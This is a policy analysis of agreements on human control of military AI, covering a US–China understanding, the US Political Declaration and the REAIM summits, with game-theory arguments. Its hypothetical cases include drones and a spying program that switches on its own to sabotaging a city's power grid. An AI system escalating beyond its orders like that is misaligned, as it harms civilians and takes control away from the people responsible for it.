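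Even the channel was only outlined, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI work to a country he believed was at least a year behind.

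### What was agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

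Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

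No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, as the American broadcaster VOA reported the following week. The closest Chinese text is an account by the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In that account, Xi asked both countries to strengthen communication on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. His remark repeated the September principle and did not mention military decisions.

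Trump was less specific than his treasury secretary, telling reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and a Fox News correspondent that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The White House did not answer a request for more detail, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

VOA cited no Chinese official who confirmed or denied Bessent's version, but that silence is weak evidence because China had already endorsed human control of weapons in its 2025 white paper. Beijing would have had little reason to contradict him even if Xi had said something much looser. Bessent had a motive to make the result sound firm because he counted it among the main achievements of the trip. But he also expected to deal with the Chinese again in December, when Trump was to host Xi at the G20 summit in Miami, and an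 outright invention would have been embarrassing. Most likely, the presidents agreed on a principle and the exact words are Bessent's.

The three largest nuclear powers could publish an agreed text when they wanted one. Hours after the Trump–Xi meeting, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration with four points. One repeated the 1985 American–Soviet formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The others concerned reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the immunity of state officials from international courts. All three governments published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of the leaders' names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026).

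None of the four points concerns AI, or who decides to launch a nuclear weapon. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* also reported that the leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI, but this may refer to the conversation around the declaration. Russia took part, as Sun had wanted, but the leaders still did not extend the Lima principle to it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

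### "Major", "involved" and "autonomous"

Bessent did not define any of the key terms in his version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. He argued that unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He also complained that nobody had worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or escalate a war.

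In one hypothetical case, an officer orders 200 drones to destroy the armoured vehicles inside a square ten kilometres wide. For the next 40 minutes the drones choose their own targets and strike without human approval. If each choice of target is a military decision, the attack breaks the rule that humans should be involved in any such decision. If the rule covers only major actions, the attacking state can easily argue that it complied, because an officer ordered the attack as a whole and destroying one vehicle is not a major action.

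In another, a warship's crew switches its missile defences to automatic in the morning because an incoming missile might give only 20 seconds' warning. That afternoon the system fires without anyone's approval. The crew was involved if switching the system on counts as involvement. Most officers would call a single interception minor, but not if the target turned out to be an airliner. Whether an action is major can therefore depend on information that neither the crew nor the software had at the time.

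Waiting for human approval would also put states at the greatest disadvantage in missile defence. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, noted that Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. Governments would have a strong incentive to define "major" so that it excluded missile defences. The agreement would not protect the harbour crew in the earlier example either, because an attack by twelve drones would hardly count as a major operation. The attacker could leave the drones autonomous and claim to have complied.

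The last case involves no weapon in the ordinary sense. A military unit plants a program in a rival's electricity network to spy on it. Weeks later the program, which has instructions to exploit any opportunity, cuts off power to a city. A person launched the program, but the software itself switched from spying to sabotage. The damage is plainly major. Whether this was a military action depends on who ran the program, so a government could avoid the rule by giving the job to a civilian intelligence agency.

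When the CNBC interviewer asked how the agreement fitted with the AI race, Bessent restated it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

| Case | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | AI not autonomous for "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer orders a swarm attack | Broken if each target is a decision | Kept if the action is the whole attack | Kept |
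| Automatic missile defence | Broken if each shot is a decision | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Program turns from spying to sabotage | Broken if the act is military | Broken if the act is military | Kept, since a person launched the program |

Only the broadest version would require much of either state, and Bessent's last version would allow all three cases. A television interview may be less precise than a treaty, and the presidents may have meant something stricter, but military planners in both countries have little else to go on. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

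"Involved" is weaker than "control", which the two governments used in Lima, and weaker than "in command", which Bessent had used ten days earlier about AI in general. A person who clicks through a list of targets is involved, and arguably so is the engineer who wrote the rules for ranking the list.

### Red lines, a definition and a hotline

In September 2026, before the Shenzhen meeting, the Brookings Institution in Washington published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Sisson, of Brookings, and Jiang, of Fudan University, set out American and Chinese perspectives. Their proposals for filling these gaps included red lines, a shared definition of human control and a hotline.

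A red line avoids the problem with "major" because it specifies a prohibited act. For instance, the two governments could agree that no weapon may strike a nuclear command post unless an officer has ordered that particular strike. Planners on both sides would then know what the rule forbids, even if they could not check whether the other side obeyed it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua makes a related case in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, calling for the two countries to define red lines and recognise each other's. She also supports Sisson's idea of starting with a ranking of risks, because an academic and technical discussion might reduce misunderstanding before officials negotiate.

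A definition would take longer, but the groundwork exists. A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event recalled that American and Chinese experts in unofficial talks found early on that they lacked shared meanings for basic AI terms, and published a glossary in August 2024. The experts also agreed that humans should stay in control of nuclear launch decisions, an aim Biden and Xi endorsed that November. This sequence suggests that unofficial talks can identify wording both governments might accept, though it does not prove that the experts influenced the presidents.

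Of the proposals, the governments have so far taken up only the hotline, in the form of the incident channel. It was the least demanding because a state can set up a hotline without deciding what it will give up.

### The chip rule of the same week

Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He treated the race to develop AI as separate from the promise about military decisions, and said the United States "must stay ahead" in that race.

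On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule restricts Chinese companies from renting the chips' computing power remotely, including in data centres abroad. Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

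Bessent has a point, because states that compete over the quality of their weapons can also agree on limits to their use. A promise about who authorises an attack does not require either country to sell the other its chips, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days after the rule appeared.

But competition tempts states to drop human approval, and the chip rule may affect the two countries differently. In the assurance game, the more a state stands to lose by keeping approval alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will keep it too. If the restrictions work, Washington would need less confidence, because Chinese forces with weaker software could take less advantage of American restraint, while Beijing would need more, because it would be holding back against a stronger opponent. The rule could therefore make restraint less risky for the United States but mutual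 restraint less likely. The effect may be small for weapons such as drones, which need far less computing power to choose a target than companies need to train a large model.

Trump's view of the race is a larger difficulty. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters the day Bessent gave his interview. A government that believes one side will soon win for good has less reason to protect its reputation for later rounds of the repeated game. The Pentagon had also announced a new command for autonomous warfare seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. The command does not contradict the agreement as Bessent worded it, which shows how little he asked the armed forces to give up.

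### Confidence-building rather than arms control

These understandings fail as arms control because they limit no weapon. Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks between the September summit and the one in Shenzhen, argues for judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, meant to reduce the danger of accidental escalation.

Lonergan argues that arms control for AI is out of reach. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in another. AI also has so many civilian uses that cheating would be hard to detect. Governments do not want to disclose what their systems can do, and they are reluctant to accept limits on a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge. But Lonergan also argues that rivals have agreed on smaller steps before, such as the hotline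 that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

Lonergan acknowledges several weaknesses. States can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Diplomats may come to value the talks for their own sake and lose sight of the military benefit. Voluntary measures are also unlikely to deter a state that has decided to attack.

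A channel of this kind can prevent a misunderstanding from ending restraint. Xiao warned in May that one country might take the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. But the channel does not change a government's incentives when it decides whether to keep human approval. A state that automates alone gains as much as before and faces no added penalty for a breach.

In the repeated game, such mistakes could end restraint even if neither state ever cheats. Suppose that each state automates for good after anything that looks like a breach, and that every year there is a 10 per cent chance of a malfunction that looks like one. Restraint then has about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If calls on the incident channel clear up half of the malfunctions, the chance rises to about 60 per cent.

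A call explaining a breach as a malfunction only works if the listener believes the caller. A state that had cheated would give the same explanation, so the caller would also have to offer something a cheat would be reluctant to give, such as the system's records or its withdrawal from service. Trump's reluctance to open up American AI to China makes it doubtful that Washington would hand over records.

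The channel might do more about errors in decision-support systems, which the Shenzhen agreement barely addresses. Lonergan cites a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. If officers had read that report and ordered an attack, they would have satisfied Bessent's rule, because humans would have been involved at every step. A call to Beijing might have exposed the mistake.

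Lonergan also expects confidence-building to provide early warning, because a state that has formed expectations about its rival's behaviour can notice when the rival departs from them. That benefit depends on definitions the two governments have not yet agreed. If American analysts saw China deploy a swarm without officers to approve its actions, they could not tell whether Beijing had abandoned the Shenzhen understanding or had decided that the swarm was not "major".

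## The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

The promises between Washington and Beijing were each a sentence or two long and did not define their main terms. The United States had meanwhile drafted a longer pledge for any government willing to endorse it. The State Department published a first version on 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, and launched a revised version that November with dozens of other governments. The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, as reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains ten measures.

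The declaration is a political commitment. In a commentary on it, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that it adds nothing to a state's obligations under international law. They know what the US government meant by the text but are not neutral about it, because Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop it, and Jenks advised the US Army's chief lawyer.

### Ten measures

Under the Declaration, governments should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to ensure that their forces use AI in line with international law. In a legal review, government lawyers examine a weapon before it enters service and judge whether soldiers could use it lawfully. Steene and Jenks would also count training in the law of war, or a system for reporting violations, as appropriate steps.

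Under the Declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Steene and Jenks note that this measure does not cover the use of those systems. Their example is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, under which senior officials review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The officials approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone fires one.

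Under the Declaration, every military AI system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and armed forces should test it rigorously within those uses for as long as it is in service. If the system keeps learning, they should check that its safety features still work. Developers should also document their methods and data so that defence staff can audit them.

People who use a system or approve its use should exercise "appropriate care" and have enough training to understand its limits, judge when to use it and resist automation bias. There should be safeguards in case a system fails, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

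Under the last two measures, armed forces should adopt the principles in practice and minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks explain that the word "unintended" is there because an army might deliberately write a preference into its promotion software, for instance to advance more air defence officers. The declaration covers such software, along with payroll, recruitment, intelligence and decision-support systems and weapons, whereas the Lima clause covered a single decision.

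The endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures, which is firmer than the Lima phrase "the need to". But six of the ten measures use "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government judges for itself what is appropriate.

### A human chain of command

The declaration comes closest to addressing human control in its introduction, which says armed forces should be accountable for their use of AI, including by using it "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A chain of command determines who gives orders to whom and who is responsible for the result. In the earlier example, the officer who sent 200 drones into a ten-kilometre square and the drones' operators were all part of a chain of command, though nobody approved any of the strikes.

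None of the ten measures requires a person to approve each use of force. The government defending the harbour could replace its approving officer with software that fires the interceptors by itself. It would still comply with the whole declaration if its lawyers had reviewed the system, a general had approved its deployment, engineers had tested it against drones and light aircraft, and the crew was trained and able to switch it off. The attacker with twelve drones could comply in the same way.

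The declaration deliberately allows for autonomy, which it describes as a system's operation "without further human intervention after activation", and sets conditions for using such systems. Even the safeguard against failure need not involve a person. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if it malfunctions. They prefer this to manual monitoring because software reacts much faster.

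Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, called the American approach "responsible speed", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. The article also quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, who called the first version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". This criticism is too harsh on the measures themselves, since an army that followed them would have safer weapons than one that did not. It is stronger as a complaint about human control, because a government can follow the declaration without having any human control over individual attacks.

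### What disappeared after February

One of the twelve points in the February draft was that states should "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, according to the version printed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* by the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. The United States, Britain and France had adopted this long formula in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted the same sentence and treated it as one of the main proposals. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons.

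| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing them | Nothing |
| Human judgement | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Switching systems off | Designers should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | Deactivation is an example of a safeguard |
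| Automation bias | Nothing | Training should reduce it |
| Audits | Auditable methods and data | Methods and data that defence staff can understand and audit |
| Exports | Endorsers should discuss how the practices apply to exports | Nothing |

According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), the nuclear clause was dropped because many of the other signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. This is the only detailed explanation, and it is plausible. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which all endorsed the November text, are parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a clause about who should control the use of these weapons would have fit poorly with the view that nobody should have them.

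Omitting the clause made little practical difference to the states that signed. The only nuclear powers among them were the United States, Britain and France, which had already made the promise. The clause would have mattered if it had drawn in another nuclear power, and Depp wanted Washington to take it to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council instead. China accepted the shorter Lima version eight months after he wrote.

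The November text also dropped the reference to human judgement. Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks discuss that change, though it bears more directly on conventional weapons than the removal of the nuclear clause. The text still expects trained staff to make "context-informed judgments" about using a system, but a commander's decision to switch the interceptors on in the morning counts as one.

### From 32 endorsers to 54

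The article in the American Journal of International Law, which went online on 30 October 2023, reported that no states had been announced as endorsing the declaration. Two days later in London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states. Steene and Jenks count 32 states in that group, while Depp counts 31.

| Date | Endorsing states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Steene and Jenks |
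| Mid-November 2023 | 46 | State Department |
| 22 November 2023 | 47 | Vergun |
| 9 January 2024 | 51 | DefenseScoop |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Akin Gump |

The mid-November figure comes from the State Department's 2023 release, which has the same name as the declaration and lists 45 governments besides the United States. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), published by the Pentagon's news service, gave the next count. By January, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz was telling reporters that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects" (DefenseScoop, *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration*, 2024).

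He was partly right. Libya, Liberia, Malawi and Singapore were on the November list. But 28 of the 45 governments belonged to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea have their own defence treaties with the United States. More than two-thirds were therefore formal American allies.

China, Russia, India and Israel were not among the endorsers. Some online summaries count China as one, perhaps because it joined a separate, vaguer call to action at the Hague summit. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*, in the South China Morning Post, noted China's absence from the declaration at the time. Shortly before the endorsers met in March 2024, TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* still listed China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the countries that had not endorsed it.

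Rivalry with Washington does not explain all of these cases. Israel, a close American partner, stayed out while its forces were preparing to use drones underground against Hamas. The Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* describes one of the systems, made by the Israeli company Elbit. The system controls several drones that can each carry a grenade-sized charge. A tested and legally reviewed version would have been compatible with all ten measures.

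The State Department hosted the endorsers' first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 participants came from 60 countries, so at least six of those countries had not endorsed the declaration. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A critic quoted by TheBlaze dismissed the meeting as "information sharing not policymaking" and said the countries whose military AI was most worrying were absent.

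### When the rival has promised nothing

That criticism raises the competition problem. Estonia, for example, endorsed the declaration but fears Russia. If Estonia thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Russia would keep human approval, the signatures of 53 other governments would not change that estimate. In the assurance game with a threshold of one half, Estonia would still automate.

The declaration mostly avoids the problem by not asking for the kind of restraint that creates it. An army that fields an untested weapon risks killing its own soldiers whether or not its enemy tests. Suppose that testing scores 3 if the rival also tests and 2 if it does not, while skipping the tests scores 2 and 1 in the same two cases. Testing is then better by one point in either case, so an army doesn't need a promise from its rival. Human approval of each shot is different because the disadvantage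 it brings depends on what the rival does, and the declaration does not require it.

Testing can still cause harmful delays. If it holds back each yearly version of a drone's software by six months, the army always fights with software half a year older than it could have had, and in a war that delay may kill more people than the software's faults would. The declaration allows for shorter tests, since "appropriate" testing in wartime may be brief. An ally would have trouble noticing that a state had shortened its tests. Steene and Jenks explain that only a state's own defence staff need be able to audit its systems, and endorsers promise to publish only "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures.

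If members lose little by making the pledge without China, they may still gain something from each other. Depp's strongest argument is that coalition partners may refuse to integrate their forces with autonomous systems they consider dangerous. He therefore wanted Washington to recruit states, such as the Philippines, where it hoped to base these systems. An ally that knows how the Americans test a weapon, what it is for and how to switch it off has less reason to object. This is a real benefit, but it makes autonomous weapons easier to deploy, which is nearly the opposite of what a pledge of restraint does. NATO members also gained little, because the alliance had adopted very similar principles in 2021.

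Shared testing methods offer a clearer gain, especially to states with little experience of testing AI. If a fault shows up once in every 1,000 engagements, an army that runs 600 trials has about a 45 per cent chance of seeing it. If five armies each run 600 trials on the same system and pool their results, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists expert exchanges and the sharing of best practices among the main activities that the organisers of a UN side event advertised. Members may be less willing to share actual test results, because these show where a weapon fails.

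The hope that outsiders will copy the model is harder to support. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) had urged Washington to begin with its closest allies. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the declaration could lead towards a binding agreement. In *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, on the CNAS website, she called its contents "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". But if everyone would agree, the signatures are weak evidence of which states would accept a rule that went against their interests. Depp conceded that talking only to those who already agree is "simply writing down an existing norm".

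Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games offers some support for starting with a small group of states. He found that a cluster of cooperators can prosper among defectors if its members deal mostly with one another. Allies do this when they train, buy equipment and plan operations, and the declaration may help there. But requiring an officer's approval is a disadvantage only in combat, and allies do not fight one another. By late 2024, China had accepted the words "prudent and responsible" about military AI in its commentary on the Lima meeting, but it had accepted none of the declaration's ten measures.

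### Washington since 2025

The second Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn or reaffirmed the American endorsement, so outsiders must infer its attitude from its other choices. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a shift from multilateral leadership under Biden to a more isolationist position under Trump. Dawn reported that the United States opted out of the declaration at a February 2026 summit in Spain, part of the series at which it had unveiled the Political Declaration three years earlier. Although opting out of the new declaration does not amount to abandoning the earlier one, the Political Declaration depended heavily on Washington, which wrote it, recruited the endorsers and hosted their first meeting.

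Many of the governments the United States had recruited later endorsed another declaration without it. Of the 45 that the State Department named in November 2023, 34 endorsed the Spanish text of the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). So did Norway and the Philippines, the two countries that Depp had most wanted the United States to bring in.

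## The REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026

The Netherlands invited governments, companies and researchers to The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with South Korea as co-host. The United States announced its Political Declaration there. South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each ended with a political commitment that any state could endorse.

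### Two middle powers

The summit came about because the Dutch parliament had called on its government in 2021 to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The final document, however, was not binding and did not mention autonomous weapons. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), the foreign minister gave a broader reason for acting: "If we leave AI to others, we are leaving our future to others."

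South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, called the country a "global pivotal state" that meant to lead in setting norms for AI. South Korea also had a commercial interest. During the summit, Korean companies demonstrated military AI in the lobby of a Seoul hotel and promoted their products to foreign visitors.

Neither country could write rules for the American or Chinese armed forces, but both rely on American protection against an adversary and would suffer from an arms race they could not stop. A middle power can also host both the United States and China without seeming to dictate terms to either. The Seoul organisers, including the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain, wanted a discussion that no single power dominated, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

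### Three documents and their endorsers

The number of endorsers varies with the date of the count. Courthouse News reported that 60 countries joined in The Hague on the closing day, while about 20 others that attended did not. By September 2025 the organisers' expert commission put the Hague figure at 58. South Korea announced 61 endorsers for the Seoul text, and the commission later counted 63.

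The number of signatories has changed most for the A Coruña summit. On 5 February 2026, the last day, 35 of the 85 states present signed, according to Dawn. On 26 February, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu counted 40 in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had reached 45 by July.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
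|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing states | 60 on 16 February 2023; 58 in a September 2025 count | 61 on 12 September 2024; 63 in a September 2025 count | 35 on 5 February; 40 on 26 February; 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Human control | "Human oversight"; humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures on "judgement and control over the use of force" | Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement |
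| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Nothing |

Courthouse News named China among the signatories of the 2023 document on the day, and RSIS also lists it as an endorser. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* noted a month later that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia had joined. China's support therefore lasted for one summit and America's for two, although Dawn reported from A Coruña that China had not endorsed the 2023 document either.

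### What a state would have to do

REAIM's *Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points, most of them about research, training and exchanging lessons. Its endorsers "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. This commitment concerns who answers for an attack afterwards, so the government with the harbour in the earlier example could let software control its interceptors and still comply by holding a colonel accountable.

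The endorsers also stress human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An officer with 15 seconds for each drone is a good example of these limitations. The phrase could mean that she needs more time, or that people should not expect much of her. The Call is unusually frank about competitive pressure. Its endorsers recognise that adopting AI too slowly may bring "military disadvantage", and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm.

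REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* (2024) came closest to promising human control. Its endorsers acknowledge that people must stay appropriately involved in the use of military AI, including through measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". A government that automated the harbour could still claim that switching the system on each morning was appropriate involvement, but it would have to make that claim about the use of force specifically, which the Call did not require.

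The Blueprint also contains the long nuclear clause that the State Department had dropped from the Political Declaration. The drafters in Seoul added that the clause was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which may have satisfied states that did not want to legitimise such weapons. The endorsers also agreed that work on responsible AI should not hamper research, development and experimentation, which shows how little they meant to give up.

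Spain wanted the third summit to turn principles into practical measures, and REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) does go further into military routine. It invites armed forces to:

- train operators in a structured phase before a system enters operational use;
- test each system for defined uses and review its legality;
- keep audit trails and report incidents;
- name an official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate policy.

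Like the testing rules of the Political Declaration, most of these steps benefit an army whether or not its enemy takes them.

The Pathways are weaker than the Blueprint on human control. They drop the reference to control over the use of force, and their main sentence on the subject concerns decision-support systems, which should support human judgement and not replace it. That sentence would apply to software that ranks incoming drones for the harbour crew's officer. The government could arguably avoid the obligation by removing the officer, because the software would then be an autonomous weapon and would no longer support anyone's decision.

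The next sentence calls for an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, which governments are to judge by the operational context, the technology, the operators' training and fatigue, and "the risks and benefits involved". This may not close the gap, because a government could cite twelve drones arriving together as the context, and speed as a benefit, to justify less human involvement.

A rival could learn a state's rules but little about whether its forces followed them. Audit trails and after-action reviews could record whether an officer approved a strike, but each state would keep its own records. The endorsers offer one another "appropriate information" about policies, oversight and methods of legal review, where consistent with national security. They may also explore visits to facilities.

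### The Global Commission's recommendations

The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) at the first summit, with a Korean chair, Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners. One commissioner was Michael Horowitz, who had promoted the Political Declaration at the Pentagon. The commission published *Responsible by Design*, which makes five core recommendations, in September 2025, four months before the A Coruña summit.

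| Core recommendation | Taken up in the Pathways, by RSIS's reading |
|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Agree, at a legally binding level, that the decision to authorise nuclear use stays under human control | No |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and rigorous testing | Yes |
| Establish a permanent dialogue open to states, industry and civil society | No |
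| Develop a central network of experts to spread knowledge | No |

The nuclear recommendation is legally firmer than the Seoul clause but narrower in scope. Like the Lima statement, it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission weakened it in the explanation under the heading, which allows states to pursue the commitment through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement". A government can rewrite a national declaration at any time, so that route would not bind it in the way the heading implies.

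According to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited the report with setting red lines against AI that selects and attacks targets by itself and against bringing AI into nuclear decision-making. Both prohibitions go further than the report's five core recommendations, which include neither.

RSIS thinks the nuclear omission was predictable because nuclear-armed states want no conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. All of them had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. This explains their resistance to a binding agreement better than it explains why the Pathways lack even the non-binding clause from Seoul. Only three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, are on the Spanish list, and Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022. The drafters may have hoped that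 leaving out the clause would bring back China, which had refused the Seoul version, but China is not on the list. The clause still stands for the states that endorsed it, because the Pathways build on the two earlier documents.

The other two omissions have a simpler cause, which is cost. RSIS expects states to be wary of paying for new bodies. The Pathways do address "upcoming REAIM hosts", and they encourage regional centres and directories of contacts, which would do part of the expert network's work. Officials from the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Britain, Singapore and Kenya had commented on the commission's report before publication, so their governments knew of the three recommendations when they endorsed the Pathways without them.

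### Why fewer governments signed

In The Hague, about three-quarters of the states attending signed on the day. The share was at most two-thirds in Seoul, where more than 90 took part, and 41 per cent in A Coruña. Late additions have brought the A Coruña total to 45, still 18 fewer than the commission's count for Seoul.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, as Dawn reported. RSIS lists the possible American annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies among the causes of that tension. An ally unsure of American protection has reason not to sign a text that the United States rejects. The Spanish list of endorsing countries is partly consistent with this. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are especially exposed to Russia and want American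 troops nearby, are not on it. But 24 of NATO's 32 members are, including Finland and Norway, which also border Russia. The four absent countries may also have feared that any restriction would help Russia, and the list alone is not enough to distinguish the two motives.

The organisers postponed the summit from September 2025 to February 2026. RSIS believes states lost momentum in between. The delay may have led a few governments with only a mild interest not to sign. It cannot explain the American refusal, because the new administration had taken office in January 2025 and would have sent a delegation with the same instructions in September.

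The United States had already changed its position at the United Nations, where it voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes the change to the new administration and geopolitical tension, among other things.

Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party, gave a more detailed account of Washington's motives. He argued that the United States wanted to protect its technological lead, keep its policy on autonomous weapons ambiguous, and make rules within a small circle of allies. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates his article. A Chinese party newspaper is a weak source on American thinking, and his last claim fits the record badly. Some 28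 of the 45 endorsers are treaty allies of the United States, and China is absent, so the Pathways were already close to the kind of rules he says Washington wanted.

Jin was better placed to explain China's refusal, though he was not speaking for the government. He objected that principles such as "responsible use" were vague and that nothing in the text offset the advantages of states that had moved early. He also argued that the framework might entrench Western dominance, that China needed room to develop its own systems, and that such rules would be hard to verify or enforce.

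According to the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, Li Chijiang, who led the delegation, urged all countries to ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control" and wanted the United Nations to play its due role. The Pathways contain no demand for human control that strong. China therefore probably refused them because of who writes the rules and whom they favour, rather than because they demanded too much human control.

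The point about early movers is serious. In the assurance game, mutual restraint scores 3 for both states and automating alone scores 2. If one state is behind and believes that mutual restraint would make its inferiority permanent, it might value that outcome at only 1.5. It would then do better to automate even if its rival holds back. The pledge would be an assurance game for the leader but a prisoner's dilemma for the state that is behind. However, the Pathways do not require either state to stop developing anything, which weakens Jin's argument.

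### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

Jin saw a "prisoner's dilemma", as did the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, in remarks to Reuters. The label fits the harbour but not nuclear launch, and it is least suited to the testing and legal reviews that make up most of the Pathways.

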